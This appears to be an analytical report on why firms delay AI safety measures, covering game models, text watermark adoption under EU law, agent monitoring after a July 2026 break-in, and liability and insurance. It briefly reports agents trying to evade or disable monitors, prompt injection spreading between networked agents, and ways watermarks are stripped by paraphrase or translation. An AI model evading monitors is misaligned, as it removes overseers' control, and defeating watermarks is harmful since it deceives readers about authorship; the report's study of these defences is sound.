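Rival standards can hold back adoption of a product whose quality nobody doubts. In early 1997, two groups of companies launched 56K modems, which connected computers to the internet over a telephone line. The two types performed equally well. But a customer whose internet provider had chosen the other type could connect at only 33K, and sales of both were very disappointing. The companies turned to the International Telecommunication Union, which issued a single standard in early 1998, and sales rose dramatically.

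In *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, Rysman (2003) attributes the stalemate to providers' incentives. A provider that picked the less common type faced less price competition in the short run, so providers split between the two types. Customers couldn't tell which type would win, so they waited. The longer they waited, the less a provider gained by choosing the more popular type. In the model, everyone adopts immediately if only one standard is available. If developers backed several incompatible formats for marking AI-made content, the companies that need to read those marks might wait for the same reason.

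### Protection that depends on the neighbours

In security, a company's protection can be worth less when other companies don't have it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes two airlines that transfer bags to each other. Screening stops every bomb in the bags an airline checks in itself, but it doesn't cover bags from the other airline. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of accepting a bomb. If its partner doesn't screen, a bomb has a 20% chance of arriving by transfer. A bomb costs the airline 1,000, and screening costs 95.

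| An airline's expected cost | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 95 | 295 |
| Does not screen | 100 | 280 |

If the partner screens, an airline saves 5 by screening too. If the partner doesn't, screening costs the airline an extra 15, because it protects against only part of the danger. In equilibrium, either both airlines screen, at a cost of 95 each, or neither does, at a cost of 280 each.

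Let $a$ be the chance of a bomb in an airline's own bags, $b$ the chance of one arriving from an unscreened partner, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of screening. Both equilibria exist when

$$a(1-b)L < c < aL$$

or when screening costs between 80 and 100 here. With ten airlines the range is about 82 to 100, so the number of airlines hardly matters, because each dangerous bag can reach only one other plane.

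It matters a great deal when one break-in can reach everybody, as on a computer network. Suppose ten companies let their AI agents exchange messages, so that a prompt injection that gets into one can spread to all the others. With the same probabilities and losses, a safeguard is worth $100 \times 0.8^m$ to a company when $m$ of the other nine have none. It is worth 100 if all nine are protected, but only about 13 if none are. Kunreuther and Heal show that as such a network grows, the value of being the only protected member falls to zero.

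The wait in that network can end by tipping, when enough companies adopt to make adoption worthwhile for all the rest. If the safeguard costs 50, six of the ten have to commit. Each of the remaining four then has three unprotected partners and values the safeguard at 51, so all four adopt. If only five commit, the safeguard is worth 41 to each of the others, and they hold out. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) studies a more general version of when a group can move everyone from a bad equilibrium to a good one, and finds that the smallest group that can do it is also the cheapest.

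Where costs differ, one company's adoption may be enough to bring in the rest. Suppose three companies in a network face the same risks, but the safeguard costs them 60, 75 and 95. It is worth 64 to a company if neither of the others has it, 80 if one does and 100 if both do. The first company therefore adopts, followed by the second and then the third. If the first company's cost were 70, none of them would start. A reward or subsidy of just over 6 to that company would then bring in all three, and that company would keep the safeguard without further payment.

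Kunreuther and Heal contrast the airlines' situation with vaccination, which each person needs less when others have been vaccinated. Some people then get vaccinated and others don't, even if they are all alike. Free-riding on a safety trial is similar, because one firm's trial makes a second one less necessary. In both cases it is enough for someone to go first, whereas each airline needs the others to act too.

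Filters against deliberate misuse may be closer to another of their examples, the burglar alarm with a sign outside. A thief who sees the sign goes to a different house, so each alarm raises the risk for neighbours who have none. If an attacker picks one of ten AI models at random, each faces a 10% chance of being chosen, but once nine have effective and well-known filters, the tenth is certain to be chosen. A developer that would suffer if an attacker used its model therefore has more reason to adopt a filter as its rivals do. But the first nine filters may protect the public very little if the tenth model is just as capable, so a developer may be right to doubt that its own filter would prevent an attack until all its rivals have filters too.

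### How an incident ends a wait

An incident can end a wait without giving anyone evidence that the measure works. Return to the two-firm game with $p$ at 0.25, where adopting the filter loses 0.5 on average and nobody starts. Then a serious attack takes place through some other company's unprotected model. The attack reveals nothing about whether the filter would have stopped it, so $p$ stays at 0.25. But managers now take the danger more seriously, and they value a working filter at 15 instead of 10:

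$$0.25 \times 10 - 3 = -0.5 \qquad\qquad 0.25 \times 15 - 3 = 0.75$$

Adoption is now worthwhile. Any value above 12 would have been enough, so a fairly small change of mind can lead to adoption. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe firms in a cascade as close to indifferent between the two choices, so a little new information, or even the prospect of some, can also reverse what the whole industry does.

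The September 2001 attacks had a similar effect on American airports. Kunreuther and Heal report that Congress then required airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs. The attackers had hijacked the planes, so the attacks were not evidence that screening bags would work. Much more relevant evidence of the danger had been available since 1988, when a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline destroyed Pan Am flight 103.

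Firms can still wait for each other after a measure becomes worth adopting. With a working filter valued at 15, following a rival is worth 2.7, compared with 0.75 for adopting at once. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm adopts in the first period with a probability of only about 4%, so there is a 93% chance that neither does. The incident has moved the filter's perceived value from the range where no firm would ever adopt it to the range where each firm wants the other to go first. If the alarm fades and the perceived value drops back below 12 before either firm adopts, neither will want the filter.

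A working filter would have to be worth 93 for both firms to adopt it immediately because of its value alone. A much smaller penalty for going without it has the same effect. Both firms adopt at once if a firm that has no filter in the first period loses more than 1.95, because customers leave or officials start asking questions. So an incident that makes the whole industry move within weeks has probably raised the penalty for being seen to do nothing, as well as the fear of another incident. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face may have helped to cause such a move to embedded evaluators.

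An attack on a company that already had the filter would make the danger look greater and the filter look less reliable. If managers raised the value of a working filter to 15 but cut its chance of working from 25% to 18%, adopting it would lose 0.3 on average, and they would keep waiting.

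## Measures that were held back or came after an incident

In the models, a wait can end with a rival's result, outside evidence, a rule that binds everyone, or an incident. Three records from the AI industry, on watermarks in AI-written text, the monitoring of AI agents, and the precautions of businesses that build AI into their products, give some idea of what ends it in practice. Three chosen cases cannot show how common delay is. Journalists wrote about the first two because a company had waited or something had gone wrong, and they would have had little to write about if every company had adopted a measure without delay or incident.

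### A text watermark that stayed switched off

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can find but readers can't notice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when a model could continue a sentence with either "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines which word it uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the few words before it determine the choice instead. Anyone who has the key can check whether a text follows the pattern. The watermark can't be applied where only one word is right, as in a sum or much computer code.

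The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this approach in 2022, and OpenAI soon had a working tool. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. One person told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

OpenAI had surveyed opinion in April 2023, according to the Journal's account, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI. People worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

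That last figure is the closest thing to a public estimate of $k$, the business a firm loses in the filter game by adopting alone. It is based on what people said they would do, and the loss depends on how much less they would use the product. If 30% of users, with average usage, each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%, compared with 30% if they all left. Willison concludes that with several capable models on sale, a watermark is both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

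In public, OpenAI gave different reasons. A 4 August update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the watermark as highly accurate and effective even against paraphrasing. But a user could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. It had given priority to images and sound, which it said people widely considered riskier. The update did not mention the risk of losing users.

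Google went ahead with text watermarking in 2024, when it extended its SynthID watermark to text from its Gemini models, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、テキスト用の電子透かし「textGrain」を導入 ChatGPTとCodexはEUから* (2026). According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users a watermarked model and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark did not make answers worse. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would stop using Gemini because others could detect their use of AI, since users were rating only the answers.

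### Adoption under European law

Anthropic and OpenAI began marking text only when European law required it. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable form. The requirement applies from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December for those already on the market (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

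In August, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of Google's watermark, citing the law. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It planned to add the watermark to older models over the following months.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October, about three years after its first tool was ready. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, over the following weeks, but only in the EU. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI said it wanted to give people a choice where possible.

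### How the detection claims held up

OpenAI's internal documents had described the earlier tool as 99.9% effective, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*. The company's figures for textGrain are lower. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 95% of those with 400. These results came from subjects such as psychology, and detection was much worse in mathematics.

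Editing weakens the watermark faster than one might expect, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the key gives each word a secret score of 0 or 1, based on that word and the two before it. An ordinary text of 400 words then scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. For the detector to flag only 1% of such texts by mistake, its threshold must be about 223. If the watermark raises the average score to 237, the detector catches 92% of marked texts.

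Replacing one word spoils its own score and the next two. If a user replaces 10% of the words, only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the signal survives. The average score falls to 227, barely above the threshold. OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages followed much the same course:

| Words replaced by synonyms | Detected in the example | Detected in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | about 92% |
| 10% | 64% | 62% or 66% |
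| 25% | 22% | 17% |

ETV Bharat gives 62% for the middle row and Mynavi News gives 66%. The example's first row matches because the invented average of 237 was picked to match it, but the other two rows follow from the arithmetic.

The old claim of 99.9% may still have been true of long, unedited texts. In the example, the detector would reach that rate at about 850 words. OpenAI's statement that the earlier method coped well with paraphrasing is harder to reconcile with the new results. Either textGrain copes less well with paraphrasing, or the earlier test involved lighter editing.

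False accusations also remain a problem. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. At the rates above, the detector flags 92 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 that students wrote themselves. If the cheating students replace a quarter of the words in their essays, the detector flags only 17 of them and still flags the same number of student-written essays, so about a third of the accusations are wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations but miss even more of the ChatGPT essays.

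InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that free programs for removing the marks spread within hours of the August rollout. These programs strip labels from files and reword text automatically. Translation, repeated paraphrasing and very short texts also defeat the statistical mark, so OpenAI's main technical objection in 2024 was sound.

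OpenAI has adopted a text watermark, though its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". At first, only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the textGrain detector, so a teacher cannot yet check an essay with it.

### What explains the watermark's delay

| View | What it predicts for text watermarks | What happened |
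|---|---|---|
| Firms wait for others to test | Rivals adopt soon after Google publishes its results | Anthropic and OpenAI took about two more years |
| Waiting for evidence is sound | Adoption follows better evidence | OpenAI adopted while still stressing the limitations |
| Cost and competition cause delay | Companies adopt where a rule binds their rivals too | OpenAI made the watermark standard only in the EU |
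| Leaders adopt and others follow | Rivals copy Google of their own accord | Anthropic copied Google's method but cited the law |

The third view fits best, with competition mattering much more than the computing required. Anthropic reports that its watermark needs no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. A company has little reason to delay such a measure for years unless it doubts the benefit or fears losing users.

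OpenAI's decision to leave textGrain off by default outside the EU also fits the filter game, even though Google and Anthropic mark text there and OpenAI would no longer be adopting alone. In that game, a firm that loses business by going first can also gain business when its rival adopts, so it may prefer to hold back whether or not the rival adopts. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that some users canceled their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, but gives no count. One was a software engineer outside the EU who objected to having his work marked.

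OpenAI may have held its tool back to keep its users, but the facts don't prove it. The survey shows that the company knew it risked losing users, and the internal debate suggests that employees disagreed about what to do. A manager who cared only about usefulness could also have decided against a watermark that a translation program can remove. The record does show that new evidence did not end the delay, because the tool still had its technical weaknesses when the legal deadline arrived.

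OpenAI handled images differently. It began attaching signed labels to images from its DALL·E 3 model in early 2024, long before the European deadline. On 19 May 2026 it also added Google's SynthID to its images, and it did the same for audio on 31 July. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reason for adding SynthID to images: labels can get lost when somebody takes a screenshot or uploads a file. Here OpenAI did follow a leader, and even used a rival's technology. The law may have encouraged the 2026 steps, since Article 50 also covers images and audio, but it can hardly explain the labels of early 2024.

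### Monitoring AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in

Developers could monitor AI agents well before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and some already monitored their models' chains of thought. It is harder to determine how much of their agents' work they monitored and what the break-in changed.

In October, OpenAI published work on detecting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI had tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable the monitors. On 13 November, Anthropic published a paper recommending restricted environments and real-time monitoring for cybersecurity tests and other high-risk evaluations. Anthropic had investigated three real-world incidents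 in its own cybersecurity evaluations.

Until an incident occurs, a developer has no record of a real failure to test its monitors on. Even then, a few incidents are weak evidence that a monitor works. If a monitor caught all of 20 recorded incidents, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Simulations can supply thousands of cases, but only of behaviour that somebody thought to simulate.

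Free-riding does not explain this record well. If OpenAI had been waiting for others to test monitoring, a rival's good results should have prompted the change, but the known prompt was OpenAI's own accident. The accident may have made free-riding easier for other developers, who could learn from the published accounts without having a break-in themselves.

OpenAI's additional work on monitoring after the break-in can't show that its earlier delay was reasonable. The same is true of how the breached firms that Gordon and colleagues studied reacted. The additional work was a sensible response, and if OpenAI had been waiting for evidence of danger, the break-in was that evidence.

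Competition would have to work differently here than it did for watermarks. An agent in an internal test has no customers who might object to a monitor, so $k$ should be close to zero. But monitoring can still use computing power and staff time, and false alarms that stop an agent slow down research. A developer in a race might therefore monitor only part of the work until an accident or outside pressure made that look reckless. OpenAI faced such pressure by November, when California sued it.

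If the fourth view is right, leading developers will extend their monitoring before anything goes wrong. The October and November publications came after incidents at both companies, which counts against this view. However, a publication date doesn't show when a company began the practice.

The order of events is consistent with the incident making managers take the danger more seriously, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had been holding a monitor back. If OpenAI had a monitor before July and ran it on only some of its agents, the case resembles the unused watermark. If the monitor covered all of them and missed the attack, the measure failed rather than being adopted late. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored before and after the incident, and why it left out the rest. The outside evaluators who gained access to its monitoring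 systems in November may be able to find out.

### Businesses that build AI into their products

Few deployers publish anything like a safety framework, so researchers have mostly learned about deployers by asking their staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The participants design, develop or deploy AI, so the results cover more than businesses that buy a finished model. The review gives the most detail on testing whether a system treats groups of people fairly, making its outputs explainable, and documenting how staff built and tested it.

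Most of the evidence is more useful for learning how people work than for estimating how many work that way. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. If 9 of 27 people said their company did no fairness testing, the true share could be from about 19% to 52%, even with random sampling. The 28 studies with surveys averaged 201 respondents, which would narrow the margin to about 7 percentage points either way. People who agree to discuss responsible AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

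Most of the 161 studies come from rich Western countries, and only nine included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies that met its criteria, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

With those limits, the studies suggest a clear change over time:

| Measure | Typical findings up to 2022 | Typical findings since 2023 |
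|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Many participants had done none, and others tested after a public incident or on their own initiative | Many companies have set procedures, and some teams look for bias before they build the model |
| Explainability | Team members improvised | Companies set formal goals, and some carry out internal audits |
| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | Designated staff do it, and it counts towards some employees' performance targets |

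Some of this change could come from interviewing different people. A follow-up by Vaast, which Deng and colleagues include, avoids this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They too saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But Deng and colleagues report that practitioners who recognise these values often don't give them priority in daily work.

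They find mostly practical reasons for this. Staff lack training, support from their organisations is uneven, and the available tools and guidelines often do not suit the product or the way a team works. Documentation falls behind when developers release new versions of a model quickly, and it is often unclear who should write it. Some practitioners also worry that documentation becomes form-filling.

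Formal requirements don't remove these obstacles. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing an official requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it, and testing remained largely improvised. Many of these companies would have counted as adopters in a survey that covered only whether they had a fairness policy.

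If companies delayed mainly to free-ride, we might expect practitioners to say they were waiting to see how a method worked elsewhere. The main barriers in the review are different. This is weak evidence against free-riding, because the people interviewed may not decide when their company adopts a measure, and executives seldom admit to letting others go first. But the complaint about unsuitable tools suggests that one company's results transfer poorly to another, so companies would gain less by waiting for others' results.

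There is also little sign that companies waited for evidence before adopting these measures. Only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments, yet use of the measures grew throughout the period. Companies may have relied on evidence outside the review, which left out papers that tested tools without involving practitioners. But the review links the growth to company policies, regulation and the spread of ready-made toolkits, and doesn't describe companies adopting a method because someone had shown that it prevented harm.

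Cost is a better explanation, if it includes staff time and attention. A company that requires fairness tests but won't assign anyone to run them has decided that the work isn't worth paying someone to do. The review also describes responsible-AI work as competing with other priorities, such as getting a product to market quickly. Those priorities may reflect competitive pressure, but a company without rivals could have them too.

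The spread of open-source fairness toolkits gives the fourth view some support, because these toolkits let later adopters use other people's work. Many practitioners in the US and UK first heard of responsible AI through company-wide policies or public debate, while those in Europe more often mentioned EU law. Privacy, the subject with the strongest existing rules, came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. These findings suggest that companies respond to law at least as much as to one another.

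OpenAI's watermark may be a better test of deployers' motives than more interviews. Since 5 October 2026, businesses that build on certain OpenAI models have been able to switch it on, and OpenAI says it doesn't make the models slower or less capable. A business outside the EU that leaves it off therefore can't easily blame a lack of staff or an unsuitable tool. It may have doubts about detection, or worry about its customers or employees. Two analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in Information Age, expect some staff to turn to unapproved AI tools to avoid such marks.

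## What rules, liability and payments do to the timing

The right remedy for delay depends on why firms are waiting. A European law ended the long delay over text watermarks, probably because it bound each firm's rivals too. A similar law would be wasteful where firms are waiting for someone else to test a measure, because every firm would have to pay for a trial when one would be enough.

| Why firms wait | What could end the wait |
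|---|---|
| The measure looks like a bad bet to every firm | Paying one firm to run a trial |
| Each firm hopes that another will go first | Settling who leads |
| A firm that adopts alone loses customers | A rule that binds all of them |
| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | Liability, or again a rule |

### Paying for one trial

In the two-firm game, neither firm will be the first to try a filter with a 25% chance of working, because the leader would lose 0.5 on average. A government can get a trial by paying one named firm slightly more than that. The follower would gain 1.575 on average, so the trial is worth 1.075 to the two firms together before the payment. Raising the money through taxes has its own costs, but they would outweigh this gain only if they exceeded $2.15 for every dollar paid.

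It matters that only one firm gets the offer. If the government instead promised 0.6 to any firm that adopted in the first period, leading would be worth 0.1 and following would still be worth 1.575, so each firm would want the other to lead. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm adopts with a probability of about 6%, and there is an 88% chance that neither does. To make each firm adopt regardless of what the other did, the government would have to offer each more than 2.075, and it would be paying for two trials when one was enough.

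When the filter has an even chance of working, a payment may not be necessary. Either firm will lead if it is sure that the other won't, so a regulator might only have to name the leader. The named firm could still refuse, hoping that its rival gives in first, but a payment of more than 1.15 would remove that temptation.

### Ordering every firm to adopt

A government could also order both firms to adopt immediately. The table compares the firms' joint profits under such an order with their joint profits when left alone. At the two higher probabilities, the figures for firms left alone use the mixed equilibrium.

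| Chance that the filter works | Firms left alone | Both ordered to adopt | One goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 | 1.075 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 5.15 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 10 | 10.04 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each firm's expected profit already equals what it would earn by adopting at once, so a mandate to do so does not raise the firms' profits. If the filter is doubtful, the mandate lowers them. Free-riding alone is therefore a weak argument for a mandate.

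Competition is a better reason to order adoption. When the risk of losing customers to a rival makes both firms wait, they earn 3.6 between them, and an order to adopt raises their combined earnings to 4. If the filter is known to work but that risk keeps both firms from ever adopting it, an order brings them 14.

Harm to outsiders can also justify an order. Let $S$ be the full value of a working filter at one firm, including the 10 that the firm keeps. With $p$ at 0.5, immediate adoption by both is worth $S - 6$ in total. If one leads and the other follows after a success, the total is $0.95S - 4.35$. Immediate adoption is better once $S$ is above 33, which means that outsiders gain more than 23 from each working filter. In general, the condition is

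$$S > \frac{C(1-\delta p)}{p(1-\delta)}$$

The threshold falls to 10.5 if the filter has an 80% chance of working and rises to 93 if the chance is 25%. It also falls when waiting destroys more of the value. For a filter with a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 33 if a period's delay destroys 10% of the value and 13 if it destroys 30%. A filter against mass-casualty attacks could easily meet the threshold if it has a fair chance of working, but one that prevents occasional rude answers probably would not.

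### Subsidies that run out

When there are many firms, a subsidy to a few can spread adoption to the rest. *Waiting for my neighbors* (Gordon, Henry and Murto, 2019) models firms arranged in lines, each linked to at most two others. When one firm adopts a technology, its neighbours' costs fall, for instance because trained staff change jobs, so each firm has a reason to wait for its neighbours.

Let $B_1$ be what a firm gains by adopting while one neighbour is still waiting, and $B_0$ what it gains after that neighbour has adopted. If the government pays a subsidy $s$ to each firm when it adopts, a waiting neighbour adopts at the rate

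$$\gamma = \frac{r(B_1+s) - \dot{s}}{B_0 - B_1}$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $\dot{s}$ is the speed at which the subsidy changes, a negative number if it is falling. With $B_0$ at 2, $B_1$ at 1 and $r$ at 0.1 a year, the rate is 0.1 a year without a subsidy. A permanent subsidy of 0.5 raises it to 0.15. A subsidy that starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.5 a year raises it to 0.65 at the start, because a firm that waits gets less money.

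Gordon, Henry and Murto prove that a falling subsidy always does better than a permanent one that starts at the same level, and that the fall should be as steep as possible. In the example, a subsidy of 0.5 that disappears almost immediately would lead about 63% of the firms with neighbours to adopt before it is gone. If the government were instead likely to cancel the subsidy very soon but without warning, the figure would be 50%. Political uncertainty about a subsidy can speed up adoption, but a planned decline does so more cheaply.

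They also consider a reward that a firm receives only when a neighbour adopts after it. For any permanent subsidy, there is a reward of this kind that does better, partly because no money goes to isolated firms that would have adopted anyway. A government could pay an AI developer each time a rival installed a safeguard based on its published design, which would give the developer a reason to explain the design properly.

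These policies suit a measure that has already passed its first trial, because in the main model every adopter benefits and nobody can discover that the technology is useless. If a filter had a 25% chance of working, a subsidy that falls steeply over time would push many firms to buy it before any of them could learn from the others whether it works.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

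A rule can apply to a model's developer, the businesses that adapt the model, or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak rule for the businesses alone can leave products less safe than no rule would. In their model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety. A developer then invests in the safety and performance of a general-purpose AI model. Last, a specialist business, such as a healthcare provider or law firm, improves the AI model for its own field and takes it to market. The developer and the specialist share the revenue.

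In the simplest example, the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding an amount $x$ of safety costs $x^2$. Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. Although the product already exceeds that level, the rule lets the developer stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway to sell the product.

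| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The developer free-rides on the specialist's legal duty. By the same formulas, the rule lowers safety when the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum slightly above 0.5 raises safety.

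With the well-chosen pair of minimums in the last row, safety doubles and both firms earn more. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the developer knows that if it added 0.5, the specialist would then add only 0.25. The minimums make each firm's promise credible to the other.

Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs take this general form and both firms would invest in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak rule for specialists will backfire. Letting the firms renegotiate their shares of the revenue does not prevent this. In the model, a rule for the developer alone never backfires. Whether a rule backfires may also depend on how the market is organised, since Tsoy does not find the effect among competing travel agencies.

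The firms in the model know exactly how much safety their spending will produce, so none of them waits for evidence. But a similar incentive could affect timing. A developer that expects every hospital will have to install its own filter has less reason to build one into its AI model now.

### What liability can correct

Liability makes a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. Suppose a filter costs 3, saves the company 2 and saves outsiders 8. The filter is worth buying if the company expects to pay for more than an eighth of the harm to outsiders. If the filter has only an even chance of working, it is worth buying only if the company expects to pay for more than half of that harm.

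Full liability would get firms to adopt the most valuable measures at the right time, but it would leave them waiting for each other to try the rest first. If liability raised the value of a working filter to each of two firms from 10 to 20, the chance that each adopts immediately in the mixed equilibrium would rise from 15% to 52%. That chance reaches 100% at a value of 33, the same value at which it becomes best for society that both adopt immediately.

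Liability can also fail because companies underestimate the danger or can't pay for the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses both problems. For example, suppose an AI product brings benefits worth 10 and has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 60. The expected harm is 12, so the developer should not release the product as it is. But a developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to pay only 3, so it releases the product. A developer that accepts the 20% figure but has only 30 to lose expects to pay 6, so it releases the product too.

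A regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the expected harm. But to lead the developer to the right decisions, the regulator would have to adjust the tax for how optimistic the developer is. Optimistic developers would pay more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

### Testing before a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. The regulator first approves the product or requires a test with a limited number of users. If there is a test, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or withdraw the product. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes or if the developer could not pay for the damage from a disaster.

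The regulator has to limit the size of the test because a developer would make it too large. Each extra user makes a clear result more likely but also exposes more people to harm, most of which the developer ignores. If the chance of a clear result rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer whose ratio of benefit to harm is twice society's will run a test four times as large as the one that is best for society, unless a smaller test already guarantees a clear result.

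Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015 that lets firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have copied it. American and German authorities have run pilot programmes for self-driving vehicles.

This policy is for products that may cause harm, but a trial of a filter usually puts the public at less risk than having no filter, so there is less reason to keep the trial small. The second stage is more useful for safeguards. A regulator could order a one-year trial of a filter and set in advance the date when it will decide whether to require the filter, ask for changes or drop it. The model has only one developer, so it cannot show how a regulator should choose which of several rival developers runs the trial.

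### Why insurers may not know what to charge

Insurance could make up for a developer's limited assets. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its client, charge more for risky conduct, and refuse cover if certain safeguards are missing. But a client that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs these effects. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

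Trout expects insurance to do most good for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because market pressure does little to prevent such harm. He also cites cases in which insurers underpriced cover to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. He concludes that the law would need to require AI developers to insure, but only against catastrophic risks. He thinks this requirement should encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly, and stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

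Any such insurer would struggle to work out how much a safeguard is worth. If a filter halves a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, installing it should earn a developer a discount of $5 million a year. But an insurer with five clients collects five developer-years of claims data each year. It would need about 60 years without a claim to rule out a yearly rate above 1%, and far longer to measure the filter's effect. Until then, it has to rely on laboratory tests and expert judgment, as the developer does.

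Some insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to answer quickly, and want public bodies that buy AI to require the largest developers to have explicit cover.

Insurance might also speed up the use of AI more than the use of safeguards. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate the decisions of 300 firms. By the end, 84% used AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. The simulation holds moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insured firms would take fewer precautions.

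### What current laws require

Three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect in January 2027, and audits become compulsory in Illinois in January 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Law firms' summaries differ on which other Illinois duties begin in 2027. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts most of them in 2028.

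| Rule | Start | What it requires | Type of requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | Disclosure |
| New York | January 2027 | Much the same | Disclosure |
| Illinois | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus yearly outside audits | Disclosure and checking |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 for marks on new systems | Risk assessments and disclosure, machine-readable marks on AI-made content | Disclosure, and a result in the case of marks |
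| White House accord | September 2026 | Independent evaluation by the six signatories | Voluntary pledge |

None of these rules requires every developer to use a specific technique. The EU's marking duty comes closest, but it lets companies choose the method. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's Act require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks, and Illinois adds independent checks.

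A developer can therefore obey all three state laws without a bioweapon filter. But dropping a filter becomes harder once the developer has promised one in its published framework. In Illinois, it must publish any important change to the framework within 30 days and give its reasons, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This requirement could help a leading developer make a credible commitment to its rivals, but it could also encourage developers to promise less.

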